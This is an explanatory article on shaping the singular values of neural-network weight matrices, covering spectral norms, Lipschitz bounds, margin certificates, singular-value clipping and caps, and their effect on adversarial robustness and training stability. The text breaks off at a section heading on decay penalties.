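# Shaping the singular values of weight matrices for robustness: clipping, decay penalties and nuclear-norm regularisation

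## What do singular values have to do with robustness?

Most layers of a neural network multiply a list of input numbers by a matrix of learned weights, add a constant vector called the bias, and apply a simple non-linear function. The multiplication stretches some inputs more than others, and the singular values of the weight matrix are the stretching factors. A small disturbance in the input grows or shrinks by these factors on its way to the output, so controlling them can help keep the network stable.

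There are three main ways to shape a weight matrix's singular values during training. Clipping lowers every singular value above a ceiling to that ceiling. Decay penalties shrink singular values gradually, in some versions only the largest. Nuclear-norm regularisation penalises the sum of the singular values, which tends to push the small ones to zero. In most of this work, robustness means stability under small, deliberately harmful changes to the input. Some experiments instead test robustness to noisy labels or disturbed weights, which are different problems.

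### Adversarial inputs and how to find them

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, and called the altered images adversarial examples. On handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise was much less harmful, even at a standard deviation of 1, when the digits were hardly readable but the network still classified about half of them correctly.

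Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple reason why small input changes can change an output a lot. Suppose an output is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. If every input moves by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by ε × m × n. Each input changes only slightly, but the change in the output grows with the number of inputs.

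Three attacks recur in the experiments on singular values:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every input value by ε in a single step, in whichever direction increases the network's loss.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the usual test, takes many smaller steps and after each one moves the input back inside the allowed range of changes.
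- AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, runs two self-adjusting versions of PGD and two attacks of other kinds, with no settings for the user to tune.

Some attacks test robustness better than others. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly both unchanged and under every allowed change. An attack can only overestimate it, because the attack may miss changes that cause a misclassification. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that FGSM underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case, and PGD can fail too. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, 13 lost over 10% of their reported robust accuracy.

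FGSM and PGD usually limit the change to any single pixel, whereas singular values concern Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. For example, each small colour image in the CIFAR-10 data set holds 3,072 numbers, so changing each number by 0.031, a common attack size, produces a change of length 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.7.

### A matrix as a set of stretches

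Every matrix W has a singular value decomposition. It pairs perpendicular unit input vectors v₁, v₂, … with perpendicular unit output vectors u₁, u₂, … so that W turns each vᵢ into σᵢuᵢ. The factors σᵢ are the singular values, which are never negative and are by convention listed from largest to smallest. W turns the unit sphere of inputs into an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes.

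The simplest matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 has these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It multiplies the first input coordinate by 4, the second by 2, and so on. An input of length one comes out with length 4 if it lies along the first coordinate direction, and with length 0.5 if it lies along the last.

The largest singular value, σ₁, also called the *spectral norm*, is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. Every input is a mixture of the vᵢ with coefficients cᵢ, and its squared length is the sum of the cᵢ². The squared length of the output is the sum of σᵢ²cᵢ², which cannot exceed σ₁² times the squared length of the input.

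The *Frobenius norm* is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, which in the example is √(16 + 4 + 1 + 0.25), or 4.61. Summing the squared entries of the matrix gives the same result, so the norm is quick to compute. It describes the typical stretch rather than the worst. Over random input directions, the average squared stretch is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of input dimensions. In the example that is 21.25 / 4, and its square root gives a typical stretch of about 2.3, compared with a worst case of 4. The gap can be far wider in a large matrix. With 1,000 input dimensions, one singular value of 4 and 999 of 0.1, the typical stretch is 0.16 and the worst is 25 times that. An attacker with access to gradients can find the worst direction, even though random noise will almost never align with it.

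The *nuclear norm* is the sum of the singular values, here 7.5. It does not square them, so small values contribute a larger share than they do in the Frobenius norm. The value 0.5 makes up about 7% of the nuclear norm but about 1% of the squared Frobenius norm.

The *rank* is the number of non-zero singular values, here 4. It counts the dimensions that survive the multiplication but, as Roy and Vetterli point out in *The Effective Rank*, doesn't measure how the matrix shapes them. A singular value of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 4. Trained matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures.

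*Stable rank* is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. For the example it is 21.25 / 16, or 1.33. *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (Sanyal, Torr and Dokania, 2019) lists the properties that make it useful: it never exceeds the rank, it changes little when the matrix changes a little, and it stays the same when the matrix is multiplied by a constant.

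Roy and Vetterli defined *effective rank* using each singular value's share of their sum. In the example, the shares are 0.533, 0.267, 0.133 and 0.067. Their entropy (minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm) is 1.137, and the effective rank is the exponential of that, 3.12. The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all the non-zero singular values are equal, which is called a flat spectrum.

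The same matrix has a stable rank of 1.33 and an effective rank of 3.12. Stable rank divides the sum of the squared singular values by the square of the largest, while effective rank measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has a stable rank of 1.99 and an effective rank of about 88. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, prefers effective rank because stable rank can stay near one when a matrix has a single large value and many other active directions. Stable rank also lacks some properties of ordinary rank. For example, *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (2024) shows that deleting a row can raise it. If the matrix just described is diagonal, deleting the row that holds the 10 raises its stable rank from 1.99 to 99. A report that a method "lowered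 the rank" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

The *condition number* is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, here 4 / 0.5 = 8. *Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) uses it as a relative measure of sensitivity, the largest factor by which a disturbance can grow in proportion to the signal. If the example matrix receives a signal of length 1 along its weakest direction and a disturbance of length 0.01 along its strongest, the signal comes out with length 0.5 and the disturbance with length 0.04. The disturbance has grown from 1% of the signal to 8%. A matrix with a flat spectrum has condition number 1, so it leaves this proportion unchanged among the directions it keeps. Whether a relative measure suits classifiers is debatable.

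| Measure | Calculation | Value | Value after halving the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral norm | largest singular value | 4 | 2 |
| Frobenius norm | √21.25 | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Nuclear norm | 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| Rank | count of non-zero values | 4 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 21.25 / 16 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Effective rank | exp(1.137) | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| Condition number | 4 / 0.5 | 8 | 8 |

The last column separates the norms in the first three rows, which measure size, from the other four quantities, which depend only on the shape of the spectrum. A method that divides the whole matrix by a number changes only the norms.

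### From one layer to a whole network

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. For a single linear layer, this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. The bias does not affect it because it cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

Szegedy and colleagues extended this to whole networks. Take two inputs a distance d apart. After the first weight matrix W₁ they are at most σ₁(W₁) × d apart. Next comes the non-linear function, most often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. It cannot push two points further apart, since for any numbers a and b the difference between max(0, a) and max(0, b) is at most the difference between a and b. The second matrix multiplies the distance by at most σ₁(W₂), and so on through all K layers:

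‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ σ₁(W₁) × σ₁(W₂) × … × σ₁(W_K) × ‖x − x′‖

Here F is the network up to its final scores, one for each class, and the double bars stand for Euclidean length. The product of the spectral norms is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, called the Lipschitz bound. It compounds with depth, so ten layers with spectral norm 2 give a bound of 1,024, while ten with spectral norm 1 give a bound of 1. For AlexNet, an image classifier with eight weight layers, Szegedy and colleagues calculated layer bounds of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4, whose product is about 790,000. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training, and most of the methods that followed developed from this idea.

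The product bound needs a small change for residual networks, where a layer adds its output to its input. The Lipschitz constants of the two branches add up, so the bound for such a block is one plus the bound for the layer (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018, *Lipschitz-Margin Training*). Standard attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the input by quantities that depend on the input, so the product bound is mostly useful for older architectures. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) review several replacements for attention, but know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

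The bound can also be far too high. Suppose the example matrix, with 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal, is followed by a second diagonal matrix with 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Each has spectral norm 4, so the bound is 16. But the second matrix stretches least the directions that the first stretches most, and together they multiply every input by 2. The bound is exact only if the strongest output direction of each layer lines up with the strongest input direction of the next. Brau and colleagues call the estimate "overly pessimistic" for typical trained networks.

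The Lipschitz constant discussed so far is *global*, meaning it covers every pair of inputs, including images that don't resemble anything real. A *local* Lipschitz constant covers only the neighbourhood of one input. At a point where the network is differentiable, it is the spectral norm of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs. Over a neighbourhood, it is the largest such norm at any point inside, which is how *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) defines it.

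A ReLU can make the local Lipschitz constant smaller than the global one. Suppose a ReLU follows the example matrix and the input is (−1, 1, 1, 1). The first output before the ReLU is −4, so the ReLU sets it to zero, and it stays at zero for any input change shorter than 1. Within that distance, changes along the strongest direction don't affect the output, and the local constant is 2. The global constant is still 4 because changes along that direction do affect the output for other inputs.

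The local Lipschitz constant is at most the global one, which is at most the product of spectral norms. The smaller values are harder to compute. The product takes a few fast matrix operations, while Tsuzuku and colleagues describe the exact local constant as computationally hard and obtainable only for small networks. The gradient at the input cannot replace the local constant, because the function may be steeper a short distance away.

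### The margin certificate

We can turn a Lipschitz bound into a guarantee about classification if we know the network's margin, which is the highest class score minus the second highest. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that **no input change shorter than margin / (√2 × Lipschitz bound) can alter the predicted class**.

To prove this, suppose the Lipschitz bound is L and the input changes by a vector of length r. The vector of scores then moves by at most L × r. To change the prediction, the winner's score has to fall by a and a rival's has to rise by b, with a + b at least as large as the margin. Since a and b are changes to two entries of the same vector, a² + b² is at most (L × r)². The sum a + b is therefore at most √2 × L × r, which it reaches when a and b are equal. If this bound is less than the margin, the prediction cannot change.

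For a margin of 2 and a bound of 10, the certified radius is 2 / (1.414 × 10), or 0.141. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, this allows a change of only about 0.0026 to each, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. An attack that changes every number by 0.031 moves the image about twelve times as far as the certified radius.

The radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial input, and the true distance may be much greater. However, the margin and Lipschitz constant alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that for any values of the two, there is a function whose prediction changes at exactly this distance. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a bound that uses the last layer's weights for the two classes concerned, which takes little extra computation. The difference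 between the two classes' scores can change by at most the length of the difference between their weight vectors, times the bound for the earlier layers, times r. The resulting radius is never smaller than that of the √2 version, provided that version uses the spectral norm for the last layer, and it is often larger.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same for nearby images, even if that prediction is wrong. Papers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified at a given radius. The true robust accuracy is at least this figure and at most the accuracy measured under an attack, provided that both figures refer to the same kind and size of input change.

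### Why smaller weights alone prove nothing

Suppose we halve the weights and bias of the last layer in the network with margin 2 and bound 10. Every score halves, so the margin falls to 1. The last layer's spectral norm also halves, so the bound falls to 5. The certified radius is 1 / (1.414 × 5) = 0.141, the same as before.

Halving all of a network's scores halves its Lipschitz bound but doesn't make it more robust. The same score is still the largest, so the network gives the same answer to every input and each adversarial example still works. Dividing the last layer by a million would make the bound tiny, but the classifier would be just as fragile. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but this holds only if the bounds are small compared with the margin.

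Scale can also move between layers. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so dividing one layer's weights and bias by ten and multiplying the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. The product of spectral norms stays the same, but each layer's singular values change by a factor of ten. A layer-by-layer table of spectral norms is therefore of little use by itself. Batch normalisation, a common operation that divides each feature by its standard deviation over the training data, can also hide changes in scale. Halving the weights that feed it halves the standard deviation too, so the normalised output keeps its old scale. Tsuzuku and colleagues found that such layers cancelled the effect of earlier methods that regularised only the weight matrices.

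The same argument applies to large margins. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that training for a larger margin between scores need not move the decision boundary further from the data. For example, doubling the last layer's weights and biases doubles every margin but leaves the boundary where it was.

The scale of a network's scores can also make an attack fail. When the scores are very large, the network's confidence in its answer rounds to 100% and the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a published CIFAR-10 defence. PGD was ineffective against the original model, but it measured the model's robustness much more accurately after they divided the scores by a constant, which changes no decision. They built AutoAttack partly around a loss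 that doesn't depend on scale. Two networks may get different results under plain PGD only because their weights differ in size.

If constraining singular values does help, then, it has to work by changing which function the network learns. It could plausibly do this through the usual training loss, which rewards large margins. An unconstrained network can obtain them by inflating its weights, but a network with capped spectral norms has to place its decision boundary further from the training inputs. The cap does not ensure that it will. Brau and colleagues warn that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, trained without regard to the margin, can produce certificates that are valid but close to zero.

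## What does clipping the largest singular values do?

Clipping replaces each singular value σ of a weight matrix with min(σ, c), where c is a chosen ceiling. The input and output directions stay the same. If we clip the matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 at a ceiling of 1, the new values are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The clipped matrix never lengthens an input, and it acts on the two weakest directions exactly as before.

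### The smallest change that meets the ceiling

The clipped matrix is the nearest to the original matrix W, in Frobenius norm, of all matrices with spectral norm at most c. We can prove this by rotating the input and output coordinates so that W has its singular values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which changes neither norm. If X is any matrix with spectral norm at most c, none of its entries exceeds c, because each entry is one coordinate of the output for some input of length one. The diagonal entry of X therefore differs from σᵢ by at least σᵢ − c wherever σᵢ is above c, so the squared Frobenius distance between W and X is at least the sum of (σᵢ − c)² over these singular values. Clipping achieves this minimum. In the example the distance is √(3² + 1²), or 3.16. Yi (2026), in *MuCon*, uses this property of clipping to design an optimiser.

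"Nearest" here describes distance between weights, not similarity in the network's behaviour. The Frobenius norm treats all directions equally, but if most training inputs lie along the strongest direction, clipping its singular value changes nearly every output. Clipping throughout training, instead of once at the end, lets the other weights adjust.

Spectral normalisation enforces the same limit by dividing the whole matrix by its spectral norm, so the example's singular values become 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The worst-case stretch is the same as after clipping, but the smallest singular value has also shrunk by three quarters, which does not improve the bound.

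| | Original | Clipped at 1 | Spectral normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 |
| Typical stretch | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Condition number | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Stable rank | 1.33 | 3.25 | 1.33 |
| Effective rank | 3.12 | 3.86 | 3.12 |
| Frobenius distance from original | 0 | 3.16 | 3.46 |

In the earlier example, a signal lies along the weakest direction and a disturbance 1% as long lies along the strongest. The original and normalised matrices both raise the disturbance to 8% of the signal's length, while the clipped matrix raises it to 2%.

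Unlike spectral normalisation, clipping also immediately changes the function a trained network computes, and rescaling other layers cannot undo the change. Spectral normalisation only rescales layers, which leaves a ReLU network's predictions the same if the biases are adjusted to match. It can therefore affect robustness only through its effect on training.

**Clipping never lowers stable rank**, which is the sum of (σᵢ/σ₁)² over all the singular values. If the ceiling c is at or above σ₁, clipping changes nothing. If c is below σ₁, the largest singular value becomes c, and each ratio σᵢ/σ₁ becomes either σᵢ/c or 1. Both are at least as large as σᵢ/σ₁, so no term in the sum falls. In this second case, the stable rank rises unless all the non-zero singular values were equal before clipping.

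Clipping never raises the condition number, because the smallest singular value falls only if it too is above the ceiling, and in that case all the singular values become equal. Clipping cannot lower the effective rank either, since it reduces the largest values' shares of the total and increases those of the smallest. The ordinary rank stays the same. Clipping therefore makes the spectrum flatter without removing any direction, but it erases the differences in strength between directions whose singular values were above the ceiling. In the example, training had made one direction four times as strong as another, and clipping made them equal.

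### Clipping without a full decomposition

The direct way to clip a matrix is to compute its singular value decomposition, lower the large values and multiply the factors back together. Yi considers this too slow for repeated use during training, because the work for an m × n matrix grows in proportion to m × n × min(m, n). The decomposition also makes poor use of graphics processors, which are fastest at plain matrix multiplication in low precision.

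Clipping subtracts (σᵢ − c)uᵢvᵢᵀ from the weight matrix for each singular value σᵢ above c, where uᵢ and vᵢ are its output and input directions. If only a few singular values exceed c, clipping needs only a partial decomposition that finds those values and their directions.

Another is to use polynomials with only odd powers. Write the decomposition as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are the output and input directions. Since VᵀV and UᵀU are identity matrices,

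WWᵀW = (UΣVᵀ)(VΣUᵀ)(UΣVᵀ) = UΣ³Vᵀ

The product WWᵀW has the same singular directions as W, and its singular values are the cubes of W's. Similarly, WWᵀWWᵀW gives fifth powers. We can apply any odd polynomial to all the singular values at once, without computing them, by adding multiples of W and these products. Even powers do not work because WᵀW maps inputs back into the input space and loses the output directions.

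The function min(σ, c) is not a polynomial, so a polynomial can only approximate it. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) developed and tested several ways to do this, designed for the optimiser Muon. Muon replaces each update matrix with an approximation of its polar factor, which makes every non-zero singular value about one. Multiplying by the learning rate η then gives an update with a spectral norm of about η. AdamW, a more traditional optimiser, scales the step for each weight separately and puts no such limit on the whole matrix.

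#### Spectral soft cap

The soft cap applies the polynomial x − αx³ and then x + αx³, where α sets the strength. The cubic terms cancel, leaving x − 3α²x⁵ plus higher-order terms, so small singular values hardly change. With α = 0.1, a value of 0.5 loses 0.2%, a value of 1 loses 3% and a value of 2 loses 31%. A value of 4 becomes −3.8, so the soft cap doesn't work on a matrix whose singular values are already far above the intended ceiling. It has to be applied after every training step, before any singular value grows that large.

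Newhouse and colleagues prove that, under Muon, the soft cap can keep a weight matrix's spectral norm at or below a chosen ceiling c throughout training. If the norm is at most c before a step, weight decay of strength λ multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη and the update then adds at most η to the norm, so the result is at most k = c(1 − λη) + η. Solving a fourth-degree equation in α then gives the smallest α for which the soft cap maps k back to c.

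For a ceiling of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, k is 1.1 and α is about 0.159. The cap then lowers a singular value of 0.5 only to 0.498, whereas ordinary weight decay strong enough to hold the same ceiling would lower it to 0.45. However, the calculation assumes that the update pushes directly along the strongest direction. If it doesn't, a singular value of 1 falls unnecessarily to 0.94. Newhouse and colleagues note that this can shrink the weights slightly, especially near the end of training. As the learning rate falls towards zero, α does too, so the cap has little effect once the updates are tiny.

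The proof requires a known limit on the size of the update. Muon's polynomial can push the update's singular values above 1, so for their largest models Newhouse and colleagues chose a version that keeps them to at most 1.145, and allowed another 5% for rounding errors. They offer no guarantee for AdamW.

#### Spectral hard cap

A closer approximation starts from the identity

min(σ, c) = ½ (c + σ − |c − σ|)

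Clipping a singular value σ at c gives min(σ, c) = ½(c + σ − |c − σ|). With c = 1, σ = 4 becomes ½(1 + 4 − 3) = 1, and σ = 0.5 stays at ½(1 + 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. The absolute value is c − σ times its sign, and we can get the signs from polar factors. If P is the polar factor of W, then cP − W has the same singular directions as W, with c − σᵢ in place of each σᵢ. Taking the polar factor of cP − W replaces each c − σᵢ with its sign. Fast polynomial methods for computing polar factors already exist, and Muon uses them at every step.

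The hard cap barely changes singular values below the ceiling, but its accuracy depends on how accurately the polar factors are computed. Yi points out that signs are hard to compute for singular values close to the ceiling, where c − σ is nearly zero. Very large values are also sensitive to error. To clip 100 to 1, the formula subtracts 99 from 101 and halves the result, so a 1% error in the 99 changes the answer by about 0.5. Newhouse and colleagues add that the approximation error does not shrink as the learning rate approaches zero, and it can build up late in training.

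#### Two-sided clipping

The same construction can impose a floor, raising every smaller singular value to it. A floor of 0.75 and a ceiling of 1 turn the example's singular values into 1, 1, 1 and 0.75. In exact arithmetic, the condition number cannot exceed the ceiling divided by the floor, which is 1.33 here. If the floor and ceiling are equal, all the singular values become equal and the result is a multiple of the polar factor. The floor does not improve the Lipschitz bound, and it strengthens directions that training had left weak. Newhouse and colleagues give the formula but did not include the method in their comparison.

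A gentler variant of one-sided clipping moves each singular value that exceeds the ceiling c only a fraction λ of the way down to c at each step. Under Muon, the spectral norm then settles at no more than c + η(1 − λ)/λ, where η is the learning rate. This bound is 1.09 for c = 1, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, and it approaches c as η goes to zero.

#### Spectral hammer

The hammer changes only the largest singular value, setting it to the ceiling. Power iteration finds this value by multiplying a vector by W and Wᵀ in turn until it lines up with the input direction that W amplifies most, which takes far less computation than a singular value decomposition. With a ceiling of 1, one application turns singular values of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 into 1, 2, 1 and 0.5. The spectral norm is now 2, still above the ceiling, so a second application is needed. The hammer therefore can't guarantee that the norm stays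 within the ceiling, because a single training update can push several values over it and each application lowers only one. It is better suited to AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate on a few directions, than to Muon, whose updates affect all of them.

### Which constraint works best in training?

Newhouse and colleagues compared these methods in 2,400 training runs. They trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 in about 1,600 runs, and two-million-parameter transformers on the text of Shakespeare in 800. For each method, they varied the learning rate and the ceiling or strength of the constraint, then recorded the best validation loss at each level of the Lipschitz bound.

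The CIFAR-10 experiments compared seven methods with Muon: ordinary weight decay, a penalty on the top singular value, spectral normalisation, projection to the polar factor, the hammer, the soft cap and the hard cap. The experiments with AdamW covered the first five.

The optimiser mattered a great deal. Muon reached both lower loss and smaller bounds than AdamW on both tasks, even with plain weight decay or spectral normalisation. With AdamW, only the hammer gave a competitive trade-off between loss and bound, and it didn't reliably enforce its ceiling.

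With Muon, spectral normalisation and the two caps gave the best combinations of loss and bound. They were also the only methods to come within 1% of the validation accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay, and their bounds were lower. The other methods came within 4%. The hammer overshot its target for most of the 50 passes through the data. Newhouse and colleagues judge the soft cap similar to or slightly better than spectral normalisation.

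Clipping preserves the weaker directions and spectral normalisation shrinks them, but the resulting networks performed about equally well, so this advantage is smaller than the algebra suggests. One possible reason is that later training updates can strengthen a useful direction again, as long as it stays below the ceiling. The comparison shows only the best run at each level of the bound, and the CIFAR-10 runs used a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

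### A test under attack

Newhouse and colleagues tested whether a lower Lipschitz bound makes a network harder to attack by comparing two CIFAR-10 networks with almost the same clean accuracy, about 45%. One, trained with Muon and the soft cap at a ceiling of 3 per layer, had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other, trained with AdamW and weight decay, had a bound of 7,618.8, about 500 times as high.

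These bounds measure a vector by its root-mean-square size, which is its Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of entries, so that layers of different widths are comparable. For a network with 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, dividing the bounds by √(3072/10), or 17.5, converts them to Euclidean bounds of about 0.87 and 435. With a margin of 1 between the top two class scores, the certified radius would be about 0.8 for the first network and 0.0016 for the second. The two networks' actual margins may differ, and the bounds don't measure them.

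The attack made increasingly large changes to 2,000 test images, measured by Euclidean distance. Newhouse and colleagues plot accuracy against distance but give no numbers for individual distances. The constrained network's accuracy declined more smoothly than the baseline's and stayed higher under the larger changes. Its average confidence in the correct class was lower than the baseline's on unaltered images, but it fell slowly as the changes grew, while the baseline's dropped sharply.

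This is direct evidence of robustness, since accuracy under attack does not depend on the scale of the weights in the way the bound does. If large scores had interfered with the attack's gradients, that would probably have helped the baseline, whose bound allows larger scores. But the experiment cannot show that clipping was the cause, because the networks also differed in optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, and the comparison included only one network of each kind. A network trained with Muon and spectral normalisation to the same accuracy would have been a more informative comparison. The clean accuracy of 45% is also low, even for this type of network, as the best in the sweep reached roughly 56% to 60%.

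### Transformers with an enforced bound

Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so capping the weights of an ordinary transformer would not bound the network's Lipschitz constant. Newhouse and colleagues therefore changed the architecture first. They removed layer normalisation, which rescales each token's features, and divided attention scores by the number of features per attention head instead of its square root. They also replaced the sum in each residual connection with a weighted average. With 24 residual connections, the average takes 23/24 of the input and 1/24 of the block's output. If every block has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so does the whole stack, whatever its depth.

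On Shakespeare text, a transformer with a bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next character. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that was larger and trained for longer, though Newhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline may have been poorly tuned. Their lowest loss, 1.20, came from a model with a bound of about 6.

They then trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text, starting from a highly tuned public recipe known as the NanoGPT speedrun.

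| Weight constraint | Ceiling | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (speedrun baseline) | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The two best-known results, the bound of 10 and the match with the baseline, come from spectral normalisation, not clipping. The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text, 2.8 billion tokens instead of 0.7 billion. At a ceiling of 8, the soft cap was slightly more accurate than spectral normalisation and had a lower bound, but neither bound is useful in practice. The modified architecture diverged during training without any weight constraint, so the constraints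 at least kept training stable.

For comparison, Newhouse and colleagues trained LipsFormer, an earlier transformer design that constrains the weights only at the start of training. It reached 30.1% accuracy with a bound of 10¹³⁰.

#### Where 10²⁶⁴ comes from

The bound is large because it multiplies the maximum growth across blocks. Each feed-forward block contains two weight matrices. If both have a norm of 16, the block can enlarge its input by a factor of 16 × 16 / 1.13, or about 227, where 1.13 comes from the rescaled non-linear function. Taking the weighted average of the block's input and output reduces the maximum growth to 23/24 + 227/24, or about 10.4. Twelve such blocks allow growth by a factor of more than a trillion, not counting the attention blocks between them.

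Attention increases the overall bound further. It compares a query vector for each token with key vectors for the others, then averages their value vectors. The bound for this step is the maximum size of the value vectors multiplied by the maximum size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger. Both factors grow with the activations, so each attention block multiplies the overall bound by roughly the square of an already enormous number. A ceiling of 1 on the singular values prevents this because the activations cannot grow.

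On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest measured activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160. A model near its theoretical limits would have produced values in the trillions. This gap supports the conclusion of Newhouse and colleagues that the bound may be very loose. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that residual connections in general do not yield tight bounds.

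Small activations are weaker evidence of robustness. The batch consisted of ordinary text, and a network that is stable on ordinary inputs can still be very sensitive to a few chosen ones. Activation size also doesn't measure sensitivity, since an output can stay small and still change abruptly. The baseline's figure of 148,480 is hard to compare because that model used a non-linear function that squares its input, which can produce very large numbers by itself. The figure of 160 does suggest that the constrained model would be easier to run in low-precision arithmetic, which Newhouse and colleagues propose as future work.

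Even the bound of 10 offers limited protection for text, because an attacker who edits a sentence replaces whole tokens. Each token enters the model as a vector of root-mean-square size at most 1, so swapping one for another can move the input by up to 2, and the bound allows the output scores to move by up to 20.

### Capped weights in 2026

Most later work that limits the singular values of weights aims to make training faster or more stable. The largest experiments rescale the whole matrix instead of clipping its largest singular values. In *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026) divide each hidden weight matrix by its spectral norm at every step and multiply it by a fixed target, while choosing updates that don't push along the strongest direction. On a language model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, their method matched AdamW's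 final loss in 19% fewer steps, and Muon matched it in 12% fewer. Activations stayed at a constant size throughout training.

Each step took 11% longer than with Muon. A simpler version that only rescales the weights added 1% to the step time. It averaged 56.2% on a set of language tasks, compared with 56.4% for the full version and 55.3% for Muon. Xie and colleagues prefer limiting the largest singular value to forcing them all to be equal, because the other singular values can then develop freely. The AI company Thinking Machines explored the stricter option in *Modular Manifolds*, a post that cites small condition numbers and Lipschitz guarantees as reasons for constraining weights.

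In *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon*, Li (2026) proposes a method closer to the hammer. Before applying each update, it removes the part of it that would raise the largest singular value. The other singular values can still grow, which raises the stable rank. Li argues that Muon needs such a cap more than plain gradient descent does. In a network whose normalisation layers cancel the scale of the weights, gradients shrink as the weights grow, but Muon's steps don't shrink with them because it discards the gradient's size. In an idealised model, the Frobenius norm of the weights therefore grows with the square root of the number of steps under Muon, compared with the fourth root under gradient descent.

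The cap is not strict, so the method provides no Lipschitz guarantee. Li's expansion shows that the rest of the update can raise the largest singular value slightly and, to second order, never lowers it. In practice, the method acts on the layer's outputs for real data as well as on the weight matrix. In a small language model, it reduced the share of output energy in the strongest direction from 74% to 30% with no change in loss. In another test, the model crashed without the cap but not with it. Li presents the work as preliminary.

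Limiting the lengths of a matrix's rows may achieve much of the same effect with less computation. *Muown* (2026) reports that under Muon the spectral norm rises along with the length of the longest row. In a model with 500 million parameters, fixing the row lengths at their starting values stopped the spectral norm's steady growth and prevented divergence at a high learning rate.

Clipping the singular values of weights is easy to confuse with clipping those of gradients or updates. Yi's MuCon clips Muon's updates. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) clips the updates of several optimisers, and can also clip the gradients to suppress bursts of noise in a few directions. *MUSEC* (Liu, Wang and Luo, 2026) clips the momentum, a running average of past gradients.

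Clipping each update limits how much the weights can change in one step, but the changes can still accumulate. Ten thousand updates with a spectral norm of 0.01 can add up to a norm of 100 if they all point in the same direction. Clipped updates can bound the weights when combined with weight decay. They can also stabilise training. A smoothed version of the method from Liu and colleagues remained stable in settings where existing Muon variants diverged.

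## What do decay penalties do to the spectrum?

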